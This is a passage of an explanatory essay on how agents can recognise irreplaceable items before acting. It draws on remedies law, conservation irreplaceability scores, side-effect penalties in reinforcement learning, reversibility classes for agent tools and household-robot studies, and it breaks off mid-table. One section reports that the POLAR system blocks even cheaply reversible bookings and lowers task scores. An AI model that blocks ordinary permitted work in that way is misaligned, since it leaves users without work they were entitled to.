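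The modern American rule is § 2-716 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small variations. A court may order a seller to deliver "where the goods are unique or in other proper circumstances." Under the official comments, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Buyer's right to specific performance or replevin*, courts should consider the "total situation", not only the object. Older cases typically involved heirlooms and priceless works of art. The typical commercial case now involves a contract to buy from a particular source that the buyer can't easily replace. A buyer's inability to "cover", meaning to buy a substitute elsewhere, is strong evidence for ordering delivery.

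In a 2007 Texas case that the *Sales and Leases Outline* adapts for students, a distributor needed alumina, an industrial raw material that only a handful of firms produced. One ton of alumina is as good as another, but the court still ordered the manufacturer to deliver because the distributor couldn't buy it elsewhere. If another producer had opened nearby, the distributor would not have needed the order, but no new supplier could replace the letters.

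A court order to hand over a unique item does little good if the defendant has already destroyed it or refuses to obey. *Sale of Chattels and Specific Performance* assumes that an English court will order the delivery of an irreplaceable heirloom, but notes that even the threat of prison may not make an obstinate seller comply.

### Is every house unique?

Judges used to presume that every parcel of land was unique, so a buyer could insist on getting the house she had contracted for without proving that she cared about it. This spared families with a strong attachment to one house the trouble and expense of convincing a court.

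The presumption began to look too broad once builders were putting up thousands of nearly identical homes. In *Semelhago v. Paramadevan*, a buyer had agreed to pay $205,000 for a house under construction near Toronto, and the seller backed out. By trial the house was worth $325,000, and the buyer chose money instead of the house, so the Supreme Court of Canada didn't have to decide whether the house was unique. Justice Sopinka nevertheless wrote in 1996 that courts should not order specific performance as a matter of course without evidence that the property was unique. This remark was obiter, meaning that the decision didn't depend on it, as ABlawg's *Specific Performance of Contracts for the Sale and Purchase of Land* (2011) points out, but Canadian courts followed it anyway.

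Sopinka had a point. No two parcels of land are in exactly the same place, but that matters only to a buyer who cares about the difference. An investor who wants to rent out a flat may be just as happy with the one upstairs. In the later *Southcott* case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that money was enough for a developer that wanted land only to make a profit. Mondaq's *Southcott Estates Inc. v. Toronto Catholic District School Board* welcomes the certainty that this decision brought.

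Other lawyers thought the change had made matters worse. *Semelhago v. Paramadevan and the Notion of Equivalence* (1999) argues that a short judgment on ordinary facts unsettled both land law and some basic principles of contract. One practical problem is that a buyer whose seller backs out has to guess whether a judge will find the house unique. If she buys another house, she can hardly insist on the first. If she waits and the judge finds that the first wasn't unique, she may lose part of her damages for not buying a substitute. The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *Contracts for the Sale and Purchase of Land* (2009) describes the test as whether a substitute is readily available, and proposes legislation to make specific performance the presumptive remedy again.

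The result of that test can change with the market, even for the same property. Speigel (2021), in *Specific Performance*, reports that Ontario's Court of Appeal treats a property as unique if the buyer can't easily duplicate it, for example because prices are rising and her deposit is tied up in the failed purchase.

American courts still presume that land is unique, but the US Supreme Court has been less willing to allow a similar presumption for patents. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), it held that a patent owner who proves infringement isn't automatically entitled to an injunction. DiSarro (2013) doubts that presuming irreparable harm saves courts much time or money.

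A presumption works well if it is usually right, if checking each case takes a lot of work, and if wrongly protecting something does little harm. Those conditions hold better for the helper than for the Canadian courts. If she presumes that all handwritten papers are irreplaceable, she will keep some old shopping lists, which take up little room. A court that forces a seller to part with a house does more harm. The helper should still drop the presumption when evidence contradicts it. Once she has read a shopping list and found nothing personal in it, she has little reason to keep protecting it as a family letter.

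### What counts as irreparable

Except in cases about land, which the law treats specially, a claimant who wants an injunction usually has to show that she faces irreparable harm. Perell defines this as an injury that money or another remedy at trial can't repair, taking into account the delays of going to court. Rendleman (1981), in *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction*, observes that judges recognise money as only a substitute that can't restore the right itself.

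After surveying more than 1,400 cases, Laycock (1991) concluded in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* that this condition by then almost never affected judges' final orders. In his view, courts treat money as adequate only if the claimant can use it to replace exactly what she lost. She can do that with ordinary goods in a working market, but with little else, so a judge who wants to grant an injunction can nearly always find the harm irreparable. "Damages are never adequate unless the court wants them to be," he wrote. When judges refuse an injunction, they do so because of the burden it would place on the defendant or the legal system.

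The US Supreme Court has not followed Laycock's advice to abolish the condition. Bray counts eleven cases, beginning in 1999, in which the Court entrenched the distinction between money and equitable remedies. These cases don't refute Laycock's survey, because judges may recite the condition more often without letting it decide more cases. Either way, the helper can use his replacement test and ask whether the owner could buy another with the money.

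Anthony Kronman gave a different explanation in *Specific Performance* (1978). He pointed out that in economic theory almost everything has substitutes, since enough of other goods could make up for losing it. A court can see what people accept in place of a thing they trade every day, but it has little such evidence for an unusual thing. Kronman argued that when judges call something unique, they mean they can't learn enough about its substitutes, at a reasonable cost, to set damages without a serious risk of awarding the claimant too little. A judge might value the coin to within $50 but think the letters could be worth anything from $500 to $20,000 to their owner, so an award of $2,500 could be $17,500 too low.

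The two explanations usually lead to the same result, but they can differ. Suppose the owner had promised last week to sell her grandmother's clock to a cousin for $3,000, and a thief now has it. No shop sells another, so by Laycock's test the harm is irreparable. But the judge has good evidence that she would accept $3,000, so on Kronman's account there is much less reason to treat money as inadequate. Kronman's account seems closer to what matters to the helper here, because an owner who was content to sell has already put a price on what she would give up.

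Scholars disagree about whether uniqueness should matter so much in contract law. Ulen (1984), in *The Efficiency of Specific Performance*, would make specific performance the routine remedy for all broken contracts. Dagan and Heller (2023), in *Specific Performance*, would keep damages as the ordinary remedy because they think people should have some freedom to change their minds after promising. They accept an exception for unique things but not for personal services. A court won't order a soprano to sing for an opera house, even if her voice is irreplaceable.

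### Freezing things until the trial

A trial may take a year, and the letters could be gone before it ends, so a court can issue a preliminary injunction to keep things as they are until it decides who is right. Even Laycock accepted that irreparable harm makes a real difference at this stage, partly because judges are reluctant to order anything before they have heard the whole case.

The leading American case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off southern California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a court order before trial must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. The lower court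 had required only a *possibility* of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court found too lenient. It also held that even if the training did cause irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic exercises outweighed it.

Richard Posner had proposed a formula for these decisions in a 1986 judgment. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial, H₁ is the harm she would suffer without the injunction, and H₂ is the harm the defendant would suffer with it. Both count only harm that the final judgment couldn't repair.

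Suppose the owner and her brother both claim the grandmother's clock, and he is about to sell it to a dealer abroad. She has a 40% chance of winning. If he has to wait for the trial, he will lose $150 that he can't recover. The right side of the formula is 0.6 × $150, or $90, so the judge should stop the sale if losing the clock would cost her more than $90 ÷ 0.4, or $225. The judge doesn't need to know whether the clock is worth $600 to her or $6,000. But a judge who applied *Winter* strictly would refuse the order, because the owner probably won't win.

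A temporary order can also cause a loss that no later judgment can undo. If the clock belongs to the brother and he wanted it at his daughter's wedding, winning the case afterward won't change the fact that it wasn't there. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, adds that a mistaken injunction may give the claimant a benefit she had no right to and will never have to return, such as a year with the clock. Posner's formula doesn't count that benefit.

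Sunstein relates irreparable harm to the value of keeping options open. Brooks (2023) thinks judges are mostly wrong to weigh irreparable harm, hardship and the public interest at this stage, because doing so lets them replace the law governing the dispute with their own "freelance efficiency analysis".

### Take and pay, or ask first

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the best-known general account of the choice between prevention and payment. An entitlement is a legal right to something, such as a house or a quiet night. If a property rule protects it, anyone who wants it has to buy it from the holder at a price she agrees to. If a liability rule protects it, someone may take or destroy it without her agreement, as long as he pays what a court or official decides it is worth. If it is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

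The same thing can fall under all three rules. A neighbour who wants a woman's house must persuade her to sell it. The government can take it for a road and pay compensation. And if she is drunk, the law may stop her from selling it to anyone.

Under a property rule, only the holder has to know what the thing is worth to her. The standard advice, given in Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, is to use property rules where value is hard to establish in advance and bargaining is cheap, and liability rules in the opposite case. The advice is still controversial. *Optional Law in Property* reports that many later articles deny that property rules are more efficient, even when bargaining is cheap, while several property scholars defend them as the default.

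Posner (1992), in *Walgreen Company v. Sara Creek Property Company*, applied similar reasoning to a shopping centre. The landlord had promised Walgreen, a pharmacy chain, that it wouldn't let space to a competitor, but later wanted to do so and pay damages. Posner upheld an injunction against the landlord. He argued that negotiation between the two companies was a more reliable way to find the cost to Walgreen than "a battle of experts" (reproduced in Occidental College's *Walgreen v. Sara Creek*). Criterion Economics' *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?* suggests that courts may sometimes call business losses immeasurable for this reason, even though they could measure them.

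Whether the thing survives can also depend on who needs the other's consent. Take the owner with $100,000 for whom losing the letters would be like losing four-fifths of her wealth. She would demand $400,000 to give them up but could pay only $80,000 to save them. A developer whose $200,000 project would destroy the letters won't go ahead if he needs her consent, but he will if he has the right to destroy them unless she pays him not to. Calabresi and Melamed likewise argue that the amount of noise neighbours agree on depends partly on whether the law starts with a right to make noise or a right to silence.

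### Hold-outs

The main objection to requiring consent is that people can abuse a veto. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract called Guidacres, with 1,000 owners who each have one parcel. A nearby town of 100,000 people wants to turn it into a park worth $100 to each resident, or $10 million in total. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, so everyone could gain from a sale. But if 600 owners demand $12,000 each, hoping to share the town's gain, and the other 400 accept $8,000, the price is $10.4 million. That is more than the park is worth to the town, so the sale fails.

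If the town can take the land at a price officials set, owners can no longer block the purchase by holding out for more. But an owner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him, when his neighbours sold identical parcels for $10,000, may be telling the truth. Calabresi and Melamed admit that he may be "sentimentally attached to his land", and that compulsory purchase would underpay him. An official can't easily tell him from someone who is bluffing. Owners can therefore hold out most easily over the irreplaceable things that most need a veto, because nobody can check what those things mean to them.

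Bargaining can fail even between two parties. Posner notes that an injunction creates a bilateral monopoly, in which each side can deal only with the other. Suppose the new shop would bring the landlord $3 million and cost Walgreen $1 million. Any payment from the landlord to Walgreen between those amounts would suit both, but they could spend months fighting over how to split the $2 million difference. Some injunctions also need continuing court supervision, which is expensive.

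Prior consent is almost impossible to get for accidents. A driver can't find everyone she might injure on the way to work and negotiate a price with each of them, so the law lets her drive and makes her pay for certain injuries afterwards. The law normally requires consent before someone takes another person's cabbages, but this doesn't mean that an arm is easier to replace than a cabbage patch.

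### When to get consent

When a loss is hard to value and the owner can be reached, an agent should get the owner's consent instead of estimating a price. If the owner of the flat answers the phone, the helper can ask permission to throw out the taped box. Whatever the answer, the helper no longer needs to guess whether the photographs are worth $200 or $2,000.

Hold-outs are much less of a problem here than in Guidacres, because the helper works for the person she is asking. The owner gains nothing by exaggerating her attachment to a box when she is the one paying to store it. If the helper worked for a landlord who needed the flat empty by Friday, the owner could demand money for every box. An agent can therefore rely more on consent when it acts for its own client than when it acts against someone else's interests.

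Consent counts for less if the owner doesn't know what she is agreeing to. "Clear out everything in the hall" may be permission to remove a box of cables, but it is poor evidence that she would give up photographs she forgot were there. The helper should say what she has found and what she plans to do with it. If the owner is drunk or grieving, the helper should wait before doing anything irreversible.

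People other than the owner may also have something to lose. If her brother's prints of the photographs burned in a fire, he has reason to object even though the box isn't his. At Juukan Gorge, Rio Tinto had the legal right to proceed, so the people who held the caves sacred had no veto. An agent who checks only who holds the legal right can miss the person who would suffer the loss. But giving everyone a veto brings back the problem of Guidacres. If five cousins have to agree before the helper can move their grandmother's piano, one of them can block the move even when the floor under it is about to give way.

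The rule also fails when the answer would come too late. If water is coming through the ceiling, the helper can't leave the clock and the crate where they are while she tries another number. She has to estimate which loss would be worse, even if the estimate is unreliable. She also can't ask about every scrap of paper in the flat, so she needs a way to decide which things are worth a call. When nobody answers and storage is cheap, she can leave the box where it is until she reaches the owner, much as a judge can order that things stay as they are until a trial.

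## How could an agent recognise an irreplaceable item before acting?

Conservation planners face a similar problem. They can't buy every wood and wetland in a region, so they have to work out which sites they couldn't do without before someone fells or drains them. Since the early 1990s they have had a measure for this, called irreplaceability. Computer scientists have separately tried to measure whether an agent could undo its next action. Neither approach measures what a thing means to its owner, so an agent has to find that out another way.

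### Three sites and two species

A planner starts with a target, such as protecting every species in at least one reserve. Suppose a region has three sites. Sites 1 and 2 both have species A, and site 3 has species B. Three combinations of sites would protect both species: 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or all three. Site 3 is indispensable in every combination because no other site has species B, so it scores 3/3, or 1. Site 1 is indispensable only in the combination of 1 and 3, because a planner who has all three sites can give it up and still protect species A at site 2. It therefore scores 1/3.

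The general formula is

irreplaceability of a site = (combinations that meet the target but would fail without the site) ÷ (all combinations that meet the target)

Ferrier, Pressey and Barrett (2000), in *A new predictor of the irreplaceability of areas*, use this proportion, counting the combinations in which the site is "a critical component". The formula appears in the same form in later applications, including *From Continental Priorities to Local Conservation*, on African tortoises, and *Identifying conservation priorities and management strategies based on ecosystem services*, on the Chinese city of Harbin.

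An earlier definition gives different numbers. *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*, a review of the field's vocabulary, quotes Robert Pressey and colleagues, who introduced the measure as the frequency with which a site occurs in the combinations that meet the target. Site 1 occurs in two of the three combinations, so it would score 2/3 instead of 1/3. The problem with counting occurrences is that a site can score well without protecting anything. If the region also had a site 4, a car park with no wildlife, each of the three combinations could include it or leave it out. That would make six combinations, and the car park would occur in three of them, so it would score 1/2. Under the formula above it would score zero, and the other sites' scores wouldn't change.

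### Counting copies of a file

The same formula works for copies of a file. Suppose the owner has *n* copies of her wedding video, and the target is that at least one survives. Then 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of copies meet the target. A particular copy is indispensable only in the combination that contains no other, so its irreplaceability is 1/(2ⁿ − 1). This falls faster than Bradford's 1/*n* curve as the number of copies grows, but both equal 1 when only one copy is left.

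The result depends on the target. One of the people Marshall and colleagues interviewed liked to have her digital things in two places. If at least two copies must survive, the scores are much higher:

| Copies that exist | Score if one must survive | Score if two must survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Target already missed |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/15 | 3/11 |

A program that tidies a disk by deleting duplicates would harm someone who needs both copies. Irreplaceability scores in conservation also depend on the target, meaning how much of each species' range should be protected. Di Marco, Brooks and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the relative irreplaceability of important bird and biodiversity areas*, estimated scores for map cells in Australia, southern Africa and Europe. In all three regions, cells inside recognised bird areas scored higher than cells outside them.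 But in Australia the contrast was weaker when the target was a flat 5% of every species' range than when it rose to 100% for species with the smallest ranges.

Di Marco and colleagues also point out that adding the scores of the parts doesn't give the score of the whole. If two cells each contain half of a species' global range, an area that covers both is totally irreplaceable even if neither cell is. Similarly, each of Windsor's two old prints scores only 1/3, but the pair scores 1. The helper should therefore score everything she plans to discard as a single item.

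A large region has too many combinations of sites to list (fifty sites have more than a quadrillion), so Ferrier and colleagues estimate the scores statistically instead of calculating them exactly. An agent dealing with copies of one file only has to count them, but it must first decide what counts as a copy. A conservation planner works from a list of species, while the agent has to guess what the owner wants to keep. If Sibel Edmonds wants to keep any photograph of her father, each of her many photographs of him has a very low score. If she wants to keep a photograph of him receiving his running medal, the one the FBI disposed of scores 1.

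The score also leaves out how much anyone would mind the loss. A temporary file that its program will never read again scores 1 if it has no copy. *Core concepts* describes a related measure, replacement cost, that comes closer to what the helper needs. Cabeza and Moilanen developed it to measure how much worse the best available plan becomes when planners have to do without a site. To calculate it, planners must work out the whole plan again, because losing one site may change which of the others are worth having.

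Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a household budget, and the owner can rebuild it from bank statements in three hours. If she values her time at $30 an hour, the replacement cost is $90, even though the file's irreplaceability was 1. The temporary file has a replacement cost of zero. Even the best remaining plan can't recover the mother's letters, so their replacement cost depends on what they are worth to the owner.

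### Two vases

Researchers who train software agents have approached the problem by considering whether an action's effects can be reversed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward doesn't take the vase into account, so the agent walks into it.

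Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for making possible states of the world harder to reach. Let R(*x*; *s*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent is now in state *x* and would have been in state *b* had it done nothing, the penalty is

(1/N) × Σ max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*x*; *s*), 0)

where the sum covers all N possible states *s*. In words, it is the average loss of reachability.

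Suppose the only things in a room that can change are two vases, one bought from a supermarket for $5 and one that belonged to the owner's grandmother. Each can be whole or broken, so there are four possible states. An agent that does nothing can still reach all four. If it breaks the supermarket vase, it can never again reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking the grandmother's vase instead also rules out two states, so the penalty is the same. Breaking both rules out three states, for a penalty of 3/4. The penalty depends on how many vases the agent breaks, but not on whose they were.

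No single weight on the penalty can correct this. Suppose the designers set it so that breaking one vase counts like losing $10. The agent will then break either vase to avoid a detour that takes $12 worth of time, which is reasonable for the supermarket's vase but dreadful for the grandmother's. If they raise the weight to $2,000 per vase, the agent will accept a $1,900 detour to save something the owner could replace for $5. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value some states much more than others, and suggest learning a separate weight for each state from human feedback. This could work, but the agent would then rely on what people told it about the vases.

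Whether an agent recognises an irreplaceable item also depends on how its model describes the room. Suppose the agent can order another blue vase. If its model records only "a blue vase on the shelf", it would treat both an heirloom and an ordinary blue vase as replaceable, because a new one would restore the recorded state. If its model tracks each particular vase, it would treat neither as replaceable. To get both right, the model would have to include only the history that matters to the owner.

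Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could expect to collect if it starts in state *s* and either takes action *a* or does nothing. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Surprisingly, the extra goals could be random. In small grid worlds, agents with random extra goals usually completed their tasks without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner it can't be moved out of, and as few as five extra goals were enough.

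Because the method uses random goals, it is useful to a designer who doesn't know what people value, but it can't distinguish the two vases. A random goal is as likely to involve one vase as the other, so breaking either has the same penalty on average. A successor, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, with guarantees on how often the agent breaks its limits. A scoring function could include the owner's attachment to her grandmother's vase, if someone supplied that information.

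### What it takes to undo something

Agents that use software tools edit files, send messages and change databases. An agent may have permission to use a tool even if nobody could repair a mistake made with it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting these agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | What can happen afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
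| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an equivalent the user accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act without authorisation |

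An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that shows who deleted a file meets none of these conditions unless it also contains the file.

The conditions apply well to physical things. If the helper moves the letters to a labelled box in the owner's storage unit, she can put them back herself. Giving them to a charity shop belongs in R3 at best, because the shop's staff would have to return them, and a customer may already have bought or read them.

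R2 is close to "replaceable" as used in this reference, so the same action can belong to different classes for different owners, and no list of tools can record what each owner would accept.

Waghmare and Sufi tested several recovery methods on text files that an agent had edited after saving the original. If nobody touched the file afterwards, restoring the saved copy worked every time. If a colleague had later changed a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

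Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent created it, but destroyed the row. In another test, the agent changed a stored value, and the database's undo command could not reverse the change because it became permanent as soon as the command that made it finished. A saved copy of the old value made recovery possible, provided nobody had changed the row in the meantime.

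So undoing an action can also cause an irreplaceable loss. The colleague's paragraph may exist nowhere else, and an agent rushing to fix its mistake may not look for it. The helper would make the same error if she restored the flat to how it looked on Monday by throwing out everything that had arrived since. She needs to check for copies before reversing an action as well as before taking it.

The same action may be reversible in one program but not in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab with the browser's own command recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab therefore can't tell whether unsaved text will be recoverable.

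This makes labelling tools difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. The sample contained 31 tools with the draft label R1, but Sufi gave that rating to only two. These figures don't measure how accurate the labels are, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change, or who would have to do the recovery. An agent that treats "restorable" as a fixed property of a tool is assuming answers to those questions.

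Developers can attach simpler warnings to their tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software, has hints for whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, and whether it reaches the outside world. Under the specification, agents should not trust the hints unless they trust whoever wrote them. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their classes, the results for 118 of 481 tools did not match the draft labels, partly because none of the hints can express R2, the class that depends on an acceptable equivalent.

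Before acting, an agent can also search for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, as the system described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does. People specify in advance which tools reverse which, and how much is lost in each reversal. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The system blocks the proposed action if the sequence scores below 0.80.

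Suppose an agent can cancel a flight for a fee, and the people who set the scores treat the fee as a loss of 0.3. The undo step then scores 0.7, so the system blocks the booking, even if the fee is only $20. In tests on simulated customer service with six fairly small models, the system improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The score measures completed tasks, so the tests show how blocking affects task completion but not how much harm it prevents. They do suggest that an agent should consider how much a loss would matter rather than refuse every action it can't reverse.

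### Whose mug is it?

Research on household robots addresses that part of the problem more directly, because a robot that tidies a home soon encounters things whose importance it can't see. A robot told to put "my cup" back may recognise every cup on the table but not know which one belongs to the speaker. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *EgoAsk* that current vision-language models can't reliably infer such facts from an object's appearance.

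Their robot therefore asks the user about objects while she is using them. She wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot. If she pours coffee into a mug, the robot checks what information it has stored about the mug, asks for something that is missing, such as whose it is or what she usually drinks from it, and saves the answer. In a study in a simulated home, 11 of 18 participants preferred this to deciding for themselves what to teach the robot or answering its questions after the task. Participants found it easier to know what the robot still had to learn when it took the initiative. However, their overall workload was about the same in all three arrangements, and some said that questions interrupted what they were doing.

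These questions concern ownership, use and storage, so a robot could know whose mug it is and where it goes without knowing whether another mug would do. But Hu and colleagues have shown a practical way to ask. While the owner is holding the mug, the robot could ask, "Would you mind if this broke and we bought another?" and remember her answer for years. A list of such answers would have been very useful to the helper in the flat, though it would need occasional updating, because an answer from two years ago may be badly out of date if the friend who gave her the mug died last month.

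Recognising what matters only helps if the robot acts on it. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, built a test from more than 8,000 artificial household scenes in which a robot has to choose between actions that serve different human values. In one, a robot clearing a storage area into bins for donation and disposal comes in with an empty bin and finds the owner looking through personal mementos in an open box. It can carry on, which would be efficient, or wait out of respect for the mementos' value to the owner, which it can't assess.

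The ten models Han and colleagues tested tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preference, the models chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. The test wasn't specifically about keepsakes, and its scenes came from other AI models, so it doesn't show how often a robot would throw out a memento. But it is a reason not to rely on a general instruction such as "be careful with anything sentimental". A rule that stops the robot from emptying the bin until someone has looked through it doesn't depend on the robot's priorities.

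### A folder marked for deletion

An agent can combine these methods before it destroys anything. Suppose the owner's old laptop is full, and she has asked a software agent to make room. She has marked a folder of 3,000 files called "misc 2014" for deletion.

The agent should look for copies first, because it can do this without knowing anything about the owner's feelings. It has to compare the contents of files and not just their names, since two files called "draft" may be quite different. It also has to check that the copy opens, isn't on the same failing disk, and isn't on the list of things to delete. Some backup services keep two devices identical, and these don't provide a separate copy because deleting a file from one device also removes it from the other. If the agent finds enough real copies to meet the owner's target, it can delete the file without much further thought.

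If a file has no copy, the agent should look for signs of personal history, such as the links to people and events that predicted attachment in the psychological studies. On a laptop, files with these signs include the owner's own photographs and documents, and anything she sent to a relative.

The agent may still find files it can't interpret, such as a locked archive with a meaningless name. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any action it doesn't recognise in R4, and an agent can be similarly cautious about unknown items. It should give a realistic probability, rather than zero, to the possibility that an unknown file is unique. But it shouldn't assume that every unknown file is unique, because then it could never clear a disk.

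Opening a few files at random is a good way for an agent to find out what a folder mostly contains. If 15 out of 20 are family photographs, most of the rest probably are too. But if the folder contains one precious document among 3,000 files, a random sample of 20 has less than a 1% chance of including it, so finding 20 unimportant files is only weak evidence that the folder contains nothing important.

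Next, the agent can make its action reversible. Instead of deleting the folder, it could move it to an external drive for three months, keep a record of where each file came from, and tell the owner when it will delete them. The helper can do the same with a dated box in a cupboard. This helps only if the owner is likely to notice in time that something is missing. Someone who looks at her tax records once a year won't notice within three months that they are gone.

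Otherwise, the agent can ask the owner, as the rule about consent recommends when a loss is hard to value and the owner can be reached. The agent can also ask before trying other checks if that would be quicker, such as when the owner is sitting next to the laptop and the alternative is comparing 3,000 files.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent estimates a 1 in 200 chance that the folder contains the only copy of something worth $20,000 to the owner, such as the manuscript of a book she spent years writing. The expected loss from deleting it is

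1/200 × $20,000 = $100

A check certain to find the manuscript would therefore be worth up to $100. If the owner values her time at $30 an hour, that would justify more than three hours of searching, and a short message takes far less time.

The $100 is a maximum, and it applies only if the agent would otherwise delete the folder. Suppose the agent could also keep the folder, and deletion would save the owner $30 in storage. Deleting without a check would lose her $70 on average, so keeping the folder is better. A perfect check would let the agent delete the folder safely 199 times out of 200, which is worth 0.995 × $30, or $29.85. The agent shouldn't spend more than that on checking, because it could keep the folder instead.

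If deletion would save her $150, perhaps because she would otherwise need a new disk, deleting without a check would be worth $50 on average. With a perfect check, it would be worth 0.995 × $150, or $149.25. The check is worth the difference, $99.25, which is close to the full $100.

Checks are rarely perfect. If the agent asks only "Can I delete misc 2014?", the owner might remember the manuscript in four cases out of ten, which makes the question worth at most $40. If the agent also lists the largest documents she wrote and the dates she last opened them, she might remember it in nine cases out of ten, which makes the question worth up to $90. The agent could therefore reasonably spend up to $50 more preparing the second question.

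Moving the folder to the external drive reduces what a question is worth. If there is a 60% chance that the owner would notice the manuscript was missing within three months, the expected loss falls from $100 to $40, so the drive is worth using if it costs less than $60. A question that would certainly reveal the manuscript is then worth up to $40. Most messages cost less than that, so it may make sense to both move the folder and ask.

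The 1 in 200 chance is the least certain number here. An agent might base it on experience: if it had deleted 1,000 similar folders and five owners had asked for something valuable back, the rate would be 1 in 200. But some owners never notice what they have lost, and others notice years later, so the real rate is probably higher. The agent often doesn't need a precise figure, though. If the chance is anywhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50, the expected loss is between $10 and $400. A message that takes up $1 of the owner's time is worth sending at either end of that range, provided that deletion would save her more than a dollar or so.

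The calculation is less reliable when the agent asks many questions. Suppose the laptop has 40 such folders. At $1 each, 40 questions cost $40 and seem to protect against an expected loss of $4,000. But if the owner stops reading after the tenth question and approves the rest, the last 30 protect nothing. The agent would do better to keep the folders that cost little to store, delete the ones with reliable copies, and send her one message about the four or five that might contain her own work.

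## Does leaving irreplaceability out make agents too bold?

An agent that works only from market prices would value the manuscript at a few cents of disk space and delete all 40 folders without asking about any of them. Leaving out irreplaceability makes an agent too bold in cases like this one, but it makes an agent too passive about some other actions.

### Five cents or $223

Let *m* be an item's market value and *s* its unpriced loss, the part of the owner's loss that the market value leaves out. Suppose an action would gain the owner *g* and has a chance *p* of destroying the item. The agent should act only if

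g > p × (m + s)

but a careless agent acts whenever

g > p × m

If *s* is above zero, the careless agent is right whenever it holds back, because a gain smaller than p × m is also smaller than p × (m + s). Its only mistake is to act when the gain lies between those two thresholds.

Suppose the mother's letters would sell for $5 as old paper, and their owner has $100,000 and would feel their loss like the loss of a fifth of her wealth. The protection value *s* found earlier for such an owner is about $22,314. A shortcut would save her $20 but has a 1% chance of destroying the letters. The careless agent puts the cost of the risk at 5 cents and takes the shortcut, but the true cost is about $223. It would take the shortcut even if the letters were certain to be lost, because it thinks they are worth only $5. On the correct estimate, saving $20 justifies a risk of at most about one in 1,100.

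The argument assumes that the agent gets everything else right. An agent that greatly overestimates *p* might avoid a safe action even though it ignores *s*. But overestimating *p* could not save the letters in this example, because even a certain loss of $5 is less than $20.

### The cheapest mover

Agents usually choose among several options, which can make the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so whoever relies on it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage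 quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The effect shrinks when some options are better than others, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and someone who picks the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, but in their 2007 correction Smith and Winkler attributed that figure to an error in the simulation.

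Random errors can make an option look better or worse than it is. Leaving out an unpriced loss always makes it look better, so an agent that picks the best-looking option tends to pick one with a large omitted loss. Suppose the helper has three ways to send the letters to storage:

| Mover | Price | Chance of losing the letters | Total cost if the letters are worth $5 | Total cost with the unpriced loss |
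|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | $60 | 0.01% | $60.00 | $62.23 |
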